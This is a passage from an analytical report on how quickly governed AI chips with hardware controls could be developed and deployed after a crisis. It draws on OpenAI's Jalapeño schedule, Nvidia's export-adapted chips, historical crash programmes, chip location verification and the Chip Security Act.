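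Sixteen months is still fast, but less remarkable. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for a leading accelerator, while TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* calls the same range typical. A government that had to assemble a team for a governed accelerator should use the 16 months as its benchmark.

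The table starts from OpenAI's date for the initial design, counted back from tape-out. The last two rows are plans.

| Milestone | Date | Months since design began |
|---|---|---|
| Initial design begins | About February 2025 | 0 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 9 |
| First chips reach the lab | About May 2026 | 15 |
| First published test results | August 2026 | 18 |
| First use in data centres | End of 2026 | 22 |
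| Most of the output | End of 2027 | 34 |

The nine months ended at tape-out, although the summary of OpenAI's announcement describes them as running from "design to production". In August 2026, nine months after tape-out, the company was still carrying out production qualification, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

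Fabrication and packaging seem to have taken about as long as they normally do for an advanced chip. Shan and colleagues report that engineers had spent only three months on bring-up by late August, so the first chips must have arrived around May, six months after tape-out.

By August OpenAI already had a revised version in the factory, although the first version worked well enough to run large AI models. The revision should do about 25% more work for the same power, and engineers can more easily trace what the chip is doing. If it also takes six months to come back, it will arrive in early 2027. This may be one reason Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually through 2027, with most of it at the end of the year.

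OpenAI expects to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems running in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), but had apparently not announced the first by early December. Its next goal is 100 megawatts. A set of 128 chips with its host computers needs about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports a target of 10 gigawatts by 2029, enough for about eight million chips if later generations use the same power per chip.

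If most of the output arrives on time, the programme will have taken 34 months from initial design, 25 of them after tape-out. Had the design taken the more usual 18 to 24 months, the total would have been 43 to 49. Roach (2026), in *This is how AI should be used*, says OpenAI halved the design time, which would shorten the whole programme by between a fifth and a third.

Nvidia's latest accelerator, Rubin, moved faster after tape-out than OpenAI's Jalapeño. Rubin taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and by late August 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping complete systems to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. OpenAI's chip had already produced better published results, but Nvidia had existing customers, server designs and production arrangements. These probably saved it more time after tape-out than a faster design would have. A government in a hurry would therefore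 have good reason to start with an established manufacturer.

### What AI tools shortened

OpenAI says its models helped engineers explore possible designs, shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and improve the arithmetic circuits. Futurum Group quotes Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, telling an industry forum that his engineers set hundreds of AI agents to work overnight. By his account, an agent runs a test or tries to improve a block of the chip, reads the logs to find out what went wrong, changes the settings and tries again.

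Much of chip design suits this method because it consists of repeated attempts that software can score. In timing closure, for example, engineers ensure that every signal crosses its part of the circuit within one tick of the chip's clock. Fixing one slow path can make another too slow, so the work may take many rounds. An agent can run those rounds overnight, and a failed attempt uses only computer time. Verification offers an even larger saving because it takes up to 70% of the effort in a chip project, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*.

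Some of the benefit was a better chip rather than an earlier one. AI reduced the area of two kinds of computing circuit by 8% and 10%, which left room for more computing power. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) summarises an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that engineers had already optimised these components before AI looked for further improvements. He said this saved weeks, but that explains only a small part of the difference between nine months and 18.

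OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the rest. Shan and colleagues, whom OpenAI invited into its labs, think the schedule shows that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. A company with those advantages might have taken less than 18 months even without AI.

AI also helped after tape-out, mainly with software. A new accelerator needs kernels, small programs that tell it how to carry out each kind of calculation, and experts usually spend a long time tuning them. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get three open-weight models, which anyone can download, running well on Jalapeño within two months, although the chip's original production plan did not include them. In one period of under two weeks, the chip's output more than doubled at some settings. Engineers could also test software on a simulator that predicted the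 real chip's speed to within 5%.

Other parts of bring-up still depend on waiting. OpenAI and its data centre partners plan to collect reliability data until January 2027, for instance.

The schedule also leaves out the independent security tests that a governed accelerator would need. OpenAI designed Jalapeño and is its main customer, so it can decide for itself when the chip is good enough.

### What Broadcom already had

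OpenAI's description of Jalapeño as a blank-slate design applies to the chip's architecture, not to everything around it. Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into a physical layout and supplied networking technology it already had. Futurum Group argues that the nine months would have been impossible without the packaging methods Broadcom had developed over a decade, largely for Google's chips.

The system's structure made reuse easier. Jalapeño's computing circuits are on a separate piece of silicon from the circuits that connect it to other chips, so engineers could develop the two parts separately. Broadcom's Tomahawk switches link the chips in a rack, and AMD processors run the host computers. The manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. That let OpenAI concentrate on the chip's computing circuits and software.

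Futurum Group, which does paid work for technology companies, doubts that others could easily repeat the schedule. It thinks a company without Broadcom's experience, OpenAI's design agents or OpenAI's knowledge of its own AI models would probably take about as long as the rest of the industry.

OpenAI's next chip will provide better evidence. In August 2026 Ho expected it to reach tape-out in the coming months, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI said its Jalapeno chip outperformed Nvidia’s GB300 in power efficiency*. The tape-out date alone will not settle the question, because engineers may have started the second chip before finishing the first. The time from tape-out to large deliveries will be just as informative. If that time is well below 25 months, much of Jalapeño's delay came from being a first product.

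### AI agents as chip designers

AI agents have since taken on larger parts of chip design. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had improved processor cores based on the open standard RISC-V and had designed one from a written specification. It is also working with AMD to improve AMD's chips. A processor core can be far simpler than a complete AI accelerator, but designing one from a specification is a much bigger task than shrinking a circuit that engineers have already optimised.

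Architect Labs' Redwood project reached a prototype in under two weeks. The prototype runs on programmable hardware, a type of chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This is a good way to test whether a design's logic works, but it does not test the physical layout of a custom chip, and it skips masks, fabrication and packaging. Redwood has not yet become a custom chip, so its two weeks are comparable to only an early part of Jalapeño's nine months.

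Programmable hardware is slower and less efficient than a custom chip doing the same job, so it would be a poor replacement for an AI accelerator. But it could be good enough for a small device that monitors an accelerator, and engineers could build that device without waiting for a factory to make a new chip.

Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that AI does best on well-structured problems whose answers can be checked reliably, and that people still provide much of the guidance. Security lacks the clear scores that exist for speed, area and power. AI agents could search a governed accelerator for flaws much faster than a human team, but the search would not show that none were left.

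### Chips altered to satisfy export rules

Nvidia moved much faster when it only had to downgrade an existing chip. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100. About a month later, Nvidia was selling a replacement there called the A800.

The rule applied to chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for the interconnect, which carries data between chips. The A100 scored 4,992, and its interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia left the processing alone and cut the interconnect speed to 400. The A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes a second each, so using only eight of them gives the lower speed.

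Nvidia had more than a month to produce the A800, because the US government had warned it on 26 August that the A100 would need an export licence. Nvidia said that production of the A800 began in the third quarter. The A800 was on sale about ten weeks after the warning, which is less time than it takes to make an advanced wafer. Unless Nvidia had started before the warning, the first A800s must have used silicon that was already finished or in the factory.

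Nvidia later did the same to the A100's successor, the H100, and then made a slower chip, the H20, when the United States tightened its rules.

| Chip for China | Original | Main reduction | New US restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Interconnect cut from 600 to 400 GB/s | October 2023 |
| H800 | H100 | Interconnect cut from 900 to 400 GB/s | October 2023 |
| H20 | H100 | Processing score cut from about 15,800 to 2,370 | April 2025 |

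The first two chips complied with the rule but did little to serve its purpose of keeping China from training advanced AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and wrote software to make the most of the slower connections. American officials had chosen an interconnect limit that Nvidia could meet without reducing processing speed, and they dropped it when they rewrote the rule a year later.

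Nvidia reduced the H20's performance more, and the chip took longer. Its score of about 2,370 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. Nvidia had reportedly planned to launch it in November 2023 but postponed it to early 2024 because server makers had trouble fitting it into their machines. Those companies already knew the family of chips its processor came from, so the delay suggests that even a familiar accelerator can need new work on the server around it.

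Rules can also change faster than companies can change their products. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia recorded a loss of $4.5 billion on stock and supplies it could no longer use as planned. A company that hurried to build a governed accelerator would run the same risk if the government later changed the controls.

The A800 suggests that a chip can be adapted quickly, but the change was an easy one. Nvidia had to remove some capability, and anyone with the chip could measure whether it was gone. Most controls on AI chips would add a function, such as checking a licence, and that function would have to keep working while the owner tried to disable it.

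### The car-chip shortage of 2021

Carmakers cancelled many of their chip orders when sales collapsed in the spring of 2020. Chip companies gave the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics, whose sales were rising. When demand for cars recovered sooner than expected, carmakers had to wait behind those customers for chips.

In early 2021 the American, German and Japanese governments all asked Taiwan to help the carmakers. TSMC said it would make 60% more microcontrollers, the small chips that run many of a car's systems, than it had in 2020. Because 2020 had been a poor year, the increase over 2019 was only about 30%. TSMC achieved it mainly by shifting existing capacity between products, a change that political pressure can bring about fairly quickly.

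This was not enough to end the shortage. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because they lacked chips. Most chip factories were already running close to full capacity, and new ones would take years to build. The US Department of Commerce found that the typical buyer's supply of important chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

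The fastest success of the chip shortage was the repair of a production line at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese company that is one of the world's largest makers of car chips. A fire on 19 March 2021 destroyed or damaged more than 20 machines and left soot in the clean room, where even a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Carmakers and equipment suppliers sent people to help, and the Japanese government asked manufacturers of chipmaking machines to give Renesas priority.

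Renesas restarted the line on 17 April, 29 days after the fire, and returned to full capacity on 24 June, after 97 days. Customers had to wait longer, because a wafer started in June still needed weeks of processing to become finished chips. Renesas expected shipments to recover in July.

The plant recovered this quickly because the fire had destroyed only a small part of it. Renesas still had the building, trained workers, most of its machines and a proven process for each product. It also had practice, since an earthquake had closed the same plant for almost three months in 2011. Governments and customers can help a great deal when a factory needs only a few machines and some extra workers, but they could do much less for the carmakers who needed a whole new production line.

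### Scarce capacity in 2026

AI companies are now waiting for chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that one large customer had told him the supply of TSMC's chips was the main limit on building AI data centres. TSMC can reassign some older production lines, as it did for carmakers, but the designers of the leading accelerators all compete for capacity on its most advanced processes.

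Packaging is at least as scarce. In most leading accelerators, the processor and its memory are mounted side by side on a layer of silicon. Futurum Group calls the supply of this packaging the industry's main bottleneck and warns that it could hold back Jalapeño more than design does, because Google, Meta and others want the same production lines. The firm also reported in October 2026 that Intel was short of substrates, the bases on which finished chips sit.

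A new accelerator could have a finished design and a place in TSMC's factory and still have to wait for memory. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity. Before 2026 began, two of them, SK Hynix and Micron, had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory they would make that year.

Large customers book far ahead. Broadcom reportedly had more than $30 billion in orders for custom accelerators by the middle of 2026 and expected demand to continue into its 2028 financial year. A newcomer would have to persuade one of these customers to give up its place in the queue, or a government would have to issue a priority order.

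Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, rather than money or space, so it designed Jalapeño to do as much work as possible per watt. In OpenAI's tests, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. A company with a fixed power supply can gain a lot from more efficient accelerators, so it might replace its old ones sooner than it otherwise would. This could speed the adoption of governed accelerators if they were among the most efficient chips available. If the controls made them noticeably less efficient, companies short of power would have a reason to avoid them.

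## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases, with all times in months. "To decide" is the time from the first request or alarm to the go-ahead, and the next two columns give times from the go-ahead. A dash means the time is unknown or does not apply.

| Programme | What existed at the start | To decide | To a first unit | To useful numbers | Ordinary time | Main means | Price paid |
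|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | A proven type of steamer | – | 9 (launch) | 24–30 | – | New yards, welding, prefabrication | Cracked hulls |
| B-24s from Willow Run | An aircraft flying since 1939 | – | 18 | 40 | – | New plant paid for by government | Changes after delivery |
| P-51 with Merlin engine | Airframe and engine | 1–2 | – | 13 | 36–60 for a new wartime aircraft | Adaptation | A short production delay |
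| B-29 | An early design | – | 32 (first flight) | After 42 | – | Large orders before the first flight | Engine trouble; testing in combat |
| Proximity fuze | Known physics, no fuze for guns | Under 1 | 13 | 29–52 | – | Daily testing, several suppliers, spending at risk | About $1 billion; many duds |
| Atomic bomb | Fission, but no chain reaction | Over 24 | 45 | 46 | – | Several routes at once | About $1.4 billion for production plants |
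| Nuclear weapon locks | A prototype switch | 18 | 7 from funding | 26 planned; 168 for some weapons | – | Retrofit kits, top priority | Weaker locks on many weapons |
| Baggage scanners | A certified scanner | 2 | In use | 13, with substitutes | – | Legal deadline | High staffing costs |
| Cockpit doors | Ordinary doors | 4 | – | 15 | – | Relaxed rules, then a deadline | One pilot can lock the other out |
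| MRAPs | Finished vehicles | 23 | 2 | 9 | – | Nine contracts, priority orders | $22.7 billion; five designs to maintain |
| American 155 mm shells | A shell in production | 9 | In production | Target missed after 40 | – | New plants | $4.5 billion |
| Covid-19 vaccines | mRNA methods | Under 1 (companies) | 2 (trial dose); 11 (authorised) | 14 | 120 or more | Overlapping trials, spending at risk | $18–30 billion |
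| Penlon ventilator | Approved parts | Under 1 | 1 (approved) | 4 | 18–24 for approval | Shared manufacturing, emergency approval | £113 million on machines never bought, across the programme |
| New British ventilators | No finished design | Under 1 | Prototypes only | Never | 18–24 for approval | Eight designs at once | Part of the same £113 million |
| A800 chip | The A100 | – | – | Under 3 (on sale) | – | Removing a capability | Slower connections |
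| Jalapeño chip | Broadcom's packaging and networking | 7 | 15 | 34 planned | 18–24 to tape-out | AI tools, money, a strong team | Not published |

"Useful numbers" is a matter of judgement, and several dates are approximate, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Patterns and their exceptions

Governments and companies have generally had more success rushing existing designs than new ones. The trucks, the Merlin-engined P-51 and the Penlon ventilator all started from working products, while none of Britain's eight new ventilators reached a hospital in time. But the fuze, the atomic bomb and the vaccines succeeded even though they were new. American shell output is also an exception, since it is still far below its target although armies have used such shells for a century.

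Most of the new products that succeeded relied on science that was already settled. The Federation of American Scientists' *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over* (2023), which draws on a meeting with leaders of Operation Warp Speed, advises governments to copy that programme only where the fundamental research exists. It suggests a technology readiness level of at least 5 on the usual nine-point scale, roughly the point at which the main components work together in realistic conditions. The advice is sensible, but the atomic bomb would have fallen short of that level in October 1941, when nobody had produced a chain reaction.

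Design and approval have usually shortened more than the build-up of production. OpenAI reached tape-out in about half the usual time, but it will wait another 25 months for most of its chips. The shell programme needed no design work and still fell years behind. The MRAPs and the American ventilators are exceptions, because their makers could use existing factories. The evidence is also thin, because hardly any of the cases include a normal production build-up time for comparison, so they show which stages took the time but not how much time urgency saved.

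A few suppliers often become the bottleneck. Only one company could make enough tubes for the fuze, two made certified baggage scanners, and three now make nearly all the advanced memory for AI chips. The MRAP programme largely avoided this problem because the Pentagon paid makers of armour steel and tyres to expand before either ran short. Nuclear weapon locks are a clearer exception, because they were delayed mainly by disagreement among officials and officers about whether to use the locks.

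Governments often meet a deadline with a weaker product, as they did with trace detectors at airports, combination locks on nuclear weapons and American missile defence. In 2006 GAO found that the Pentagon had fielded its first missile defences faster than planned, but in smaller numbers and about $1 billion over its cost goal. Delays to flight tests also left their performance unverified. The exceptions are the vaccines and the cockpit doors, which met a high standard on time. The Army kept its standard for shells but missed the date.

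A weaker product can still be the right choice. Fuzes that failed half the time were far better than the alternative. The danger is that a stopgap stays in use too long, as some of the combination locks did for at least 15 years.

### Tests against opponents who adapt

A vaccine trial measures protection against a virus that spreads the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. In a blast test, engineers set off a known charge under a vehicle and measure the damage. Both kinds of test predict later performance well if later conditions resemble the test conditions. A statistical rule of thumb is that if n random trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, so after 300 trials without a failure, it is probably below 1%.

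This reasoning doesn't work for a security device, because attackers don't choose their attempts at random. Suppose a design flaw lets one wrong code in a million open a lock. Testers who try 10,000 different codes at random have only a 1% chance of finding it. They will probably find nothing and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%, which is correct for random codes. But an attacker who discovers that code can use it every time, on every copy of the lock, so the failure rate rises from almost zero to 100% even though the lock hasn't changed since it passed the test.

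Some of the other programmes faced a milder version of this problem. Insurgents in Iraq attacked Humvees from underneath once the side armour improved, so a blast test could cover only the attacks engineers had anticipated. Allied commanders at first kept the proximity fuze out of land battles because the enemy might have learned to jam it. From its first day in service, a governed accelerator would face opponents who adapt in these ways.

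### Research on time and cost

In theory, speed costs more because it means paying for attempts that may turn out to be unnecessary. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, imagined a technical problem with several possible solutions, each with the same cost and chance of success. In one of his examples, ten approaches each have a 20% chance, so the chance that at least one works is 89%. A patient government would try one at a time and stop at the first success, while a government in a hurry would pay for all ten at once. The table gives the average result for three schedules, assuming each attempt takes one year.

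| Schedule | Expected years | Expected number of attempts paid for |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Five, then five more if needed | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| All ten at once | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Moving to two batches saves about three years and requires two extra attempts, while saving the last third of a year requires more than three. Scherer found that, under a wide range of assumptions, costs rise at an increasing rate as development time shrinks. He concluded that running approaches at the same time makes most sense when early success is very valuable, which fits the vaccines. He also warned that the trade-off is exceptionally hard to measure, because nobody can run the same project twice at different speeds.

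Studies of actual weapons programmes have not found a clear penalty for haste. In a review of the research, Williamson cites a correlation of 0.57 between delays and cost overruns, so programmes that run late also tend to go over budget. This does not show that haste saves money, because the same technical problems can cause both delays and overruns.

Glass (1988), in the Congressional Budget Office study *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, measured the overlap between development and production for 14 weapons developed in the 1970s. His measure was how much of the initial field testing remained when the Pentagon approved production. The four programmes with the most overlap averaged 288% of their planned unit cost, compared with 233% for the middle group and 193% for the group with the least. Across all 14, overlap explained about 14% of the variation in cost growth and almost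 none of the variation in delay.

Even the link with cost is weak. Without one programme, the Copperhead guided artillery shell, the high-overlap group's average falls from 288% to 208%, below the middle group's. Glass also had to measure delay against each programme's own plan, so an ambitious programme could finish late and still deliver sooner than a cautious one would have.

### The F-35

The F-35 fighter shows the risk of starting production while tests are still finding faults. When the Pentagon began the programme in 2001, it planned to overlap development, testing and production heavily. GAO warned early on that the Pentagon might buy 360 aircraft, for about $57 billion, before development flight tests ended.

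The Pentagon later slowed its purchases, but it still had to repair many of the aircraft it had bought. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013), the programme office expected to spend about $900 million on repairs to the 58 American aircraft in the first four orders. That is $15.5 million each, or about 8% of the average contract cost of $195 million. The office forecast another $827 million for the next six orders, bringing the total to about $1.7 billion. Later Pentagon estimates of the total were similar, at $1.69 billion according to Drew and $1.76 billion a year later according to Inside Defense.

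Repairs were a small part of the programme's cost growth. Between 2001 and 2012 the estimated cost of developing and buying the fleet rose by $163 billion, almost 100 times the repair bill. GAO blames the growth largely on overlap and on decisions made with too little knowledge of the product, but does not say how much each contributed. An aircraft this ambitious would probably have gone well over budget on a slower schedule too.

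The overlap also did not produce a finished aircraft early. The original development programme ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). GAO has completed a 2026 edition of this annual review, but the Pentagon has kept it from the public (Allison, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, 2026).

Delivery counts also overstate how many F-35s are usable. In 2017 the head of the programme suggested leaving 108 early Air Force jets short of full combat ability because of the cost of modifying them, according to POGO's *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* (2026) says the newest jets still could not fly in combat in June 2026. Officials told GAO that the services had bought more aircraft early on instead of building enough repair capacity. The share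 of time that F-35s were ready for all their missions fell from 38% in 2021 to 25% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026).

### The crash programmes people forget

People mostly remember crash programmes that worked, which makes haste look safer than it is. The US Army began buying the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun well before it had finished testing the weapon. The tests then raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness, especially at long range, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Army had bought 146 guns.

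The Pentagon had a similar failure with the interceptors in its missile defence system, which it rushed to field in 2004 and 2005. The first interceptors needed "extensive and expensive" retrofits, according to SpaceNews. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes GAO's finding that manufacturers delivered 12 interceptors of a newer type even though that type failed both its flight tests. The Pentagon halted deliveries in 2011. By then, GAO reported, the expected cost of proving the design in flight had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion.

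The American swine flu programme of 1976 is a less encouraging precedent for Operation Warp Speed. President Ford announced it in March to prevent an epidemic that never came, and health workers began vaccinating people in October. They had vaccinated more than 40 million people by December, when the government stopped the programme because some of those vaccinated had developed a rare paralysing illness.

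Germany also rushed weapons into use during the Second World War. According to *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the V-1 and V-2 missiles, first used in 1944, brought little military advantage compared with what faster work on jet fighters or anti-aircraft rockets could have achieved. Baxter blames rivalry between research groups and Hitler's interference. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) similarly finds that competing agencies held back German radar, while central direction helped British radar. Good organisation may therefore explain some of the successes that seem to result from urgency.

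Following every programme from its start avoids remembering only the successes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) does this for a Pentagon procedure meant to deliver prototypes or equipment within five years. Of 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. Nine programmes that started with several such technologies made only limited progress on them. These results suggest that a short official schedule does little by itself to make a technology ready, although these were not emergency programmes.

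### Is there a typical speed-up?

Only a few of the cases have a usual time to compare with, and the speedups vary widely. The first Covid-19 vaccine arrived about 11 times faster than a ten-year programme, but only about four times faster than the previous record. Penlon won emergency approval roughly 20 times faster than a ventilator normally wins full approval. The Merlin-engined P-51 was developed 2.5 to 4 times faster than a new wartime aircraft.

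How much faster Jalapeño's development was than usual depends on the start and end points used. OpenAI took nine months to reach tape-out, which is two to 2.7 times faster than usual. Measured from the first hiring, the speed-up is only 1.1 to 1.5 times. If the chip's production plan holds, the programme will be 1.3 to 1.4 times faster than usual from initial design to most of the output.

An average of these figures would mean little, because they cover different stages and come mainly from successes. Anyone planning a new programme would do better to estimate each stage separately, from the most similar case. For example, Willow Run is a reasonable guide to starting up a large new factory, and Penlon is a reasonable guide to getting emergency approval for a machine built from approved parts.

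## Could governed AI chips be rushed after a crisis?

No government has tried to rush governed AI chips into use, so the best guide is how fast each stage went in other programmes. The timeline also depends heavily on how much control a government wants. Within months, it could find out roughly where many of the newest chips are, because Nvidia already has software for that. It would take years to develop limits on what a chip can do that are secure enough for rival governments to rely on.

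Inspections could start before any new technology was ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors could immediately count the chips in known data centres and set up cameras to make sure none were removed. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but it could not be used efficiently in a large training run. These limits would need only minor changes to existing equipment, though the owners would have to let inspectors in.

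### Three routes to control

The fastest route is to install new software or firmware on accelerators already in use. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device. Many chips load it only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature, so owners cannot change it as easily as ordinary software. Petrie and Aarne suggest firmware that would stop an accelerator from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed its licence. The regulator could ask for evidence that the owner had followed the rules before renewing it. But this relies on the chip's existing security, which a skilled owner may be able to get round.

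A retrofit would add a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. It could plug into a spare slot meant for a storage drive, or replace the network card, which carries data between the accelerator and other machines. Because an owner could unplug it, it would also need an enclosure. This could be tamper-evident, which shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, or tamper-responsive, which permanently disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think replacing the network card is promising, partly because a company other than the accelerator's designer might be able to do it.

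New chips would have the controls built in, which makes them harder to remove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to block essential functions if the chip lacks a valid licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Finding space for the controls would take much less time than designing them, proving them secure and manufacturing the new chip.

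The table shows how far each route had got by late 2026, as far as published work shows.

| Route | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nvidia's location software; start-ups' tools for recording how a model was trained | Limits on use; protection against a determined owner |
| Firmware | Signed firmware and counters of a chip's operations | A public version that enforces licences |
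| Retrofit | A prototype that measures power use | A finished guarantee processor and enclosure |
| New silicon | Detailed proposals; open-source security processors | A working accelerator with the controls |

The counters on an H100 already record the number of calculations it does, which is close to what a limit on training would need. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for controls against an owner who wants to cheat.

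### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional way to monitor GPU health. It reports temperature, power use and faults, and cannot change how a chip runs. The company also said its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

The tool was generally available by May 2026. Nvidia says the tool can check daily that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, using a process called attestation. The chip signs a report on its configuration with a secret key stored inside it, and a server compares the report with the expected values. This works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips such as the H100 can report on their health, but the tool cannot check in this way that they are unaltered.

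On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out its GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia has sold millions, so this is a few percent at most. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not say when the requirement will start, which models it covers, or what will happen to companies that refuse.

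Even so, the requirement came less than a year after the first announcement, without an AI crisis. Governments also have leverage over buyers who need export licences. A sales executive at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval to buy GPUs.

A stronger way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using its secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

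maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond shows that the chip is within 150 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can make it seem closer only if another device has the chip's key.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds this method more robust than most alternatives and affordable, though not cheap. It recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also cannot show who is using the chip or for what.

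### Is the technology ready?

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips himself, told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In November 2026 he said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could carry out the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, a bill he supports. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

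The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had told Congress in March that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its members would have to pay for the measures and might lose sales, so it has a reason to stress the difficulties. Foster has the opposite incentive because he wants his bill to pass.

The two sides disagree less than it appears. Nvidia's own software makes it hard to call basic location reports "infeasible", but it is fair to call location checks "untested", because nobody has shown that they work on millions of chips whose owners are trying to cheat. CSET recommends that companies first try different methods, and that the government choose one only after a testing period.

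Stronger controls are further from ready. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Reuters reported that stopping unlicensed chips from starting up would be technically harder than checking their location. Ansari finds that the most useful controls for international agreements are also the least developed. A government that wanted controls working within months of a crisis would therefore get reports about chips before it got limits on them.

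### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to fight smuggling. The bill would have given the Department of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location checks. A House committee approved a slower version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version allows a year before exported chips must have a mechanism that can detect illegal diversion. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, suspects that industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines.

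The committee's text also accepts several kinds of mechanism, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back before the visit. The Department of Commerce could prevent this by requiring surprise visits. Without that requirement, the department could meet the deadline with a weak substitute, much as airports did with baggage scanners.

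In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) calls this a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the US and China. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, and leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 5 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good.

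If the Act becomes law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline, the requirement will begin by December 2027, 31 months after the bill's introduction, and Congress will have spent 19 of those months deciding. The Act would apply to chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them, so it would not cover data centres in the United States. It also deals with where chips are, not how people use them. After a crisis caused by an AI system trained in an American data centre, the Act would provide useful experience with tracking but little direct control.

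### Published lead times for stronger controls

The main published estimates for stronger controls count different things.

| Estimate | Development | Spread | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 2024 | 1.5–4 years | 4 more years | Built-in controls, until enough chips have them |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1–3 years for retrofits, 2–5 for new chips | Not included | Research and development |
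| Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 more years | Built-in controls, until older chips are no longer useful for frontier AI |

The stages add up to 5.5 to 8 years in the estimates Ansari cites from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and 3.7 to 7.9 years in Petrie and Aarne's. Onni Aarne helped write both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Petrie and Aarne call their development figure a rough estimate, and they start counting only when the manufacturer begins active work.

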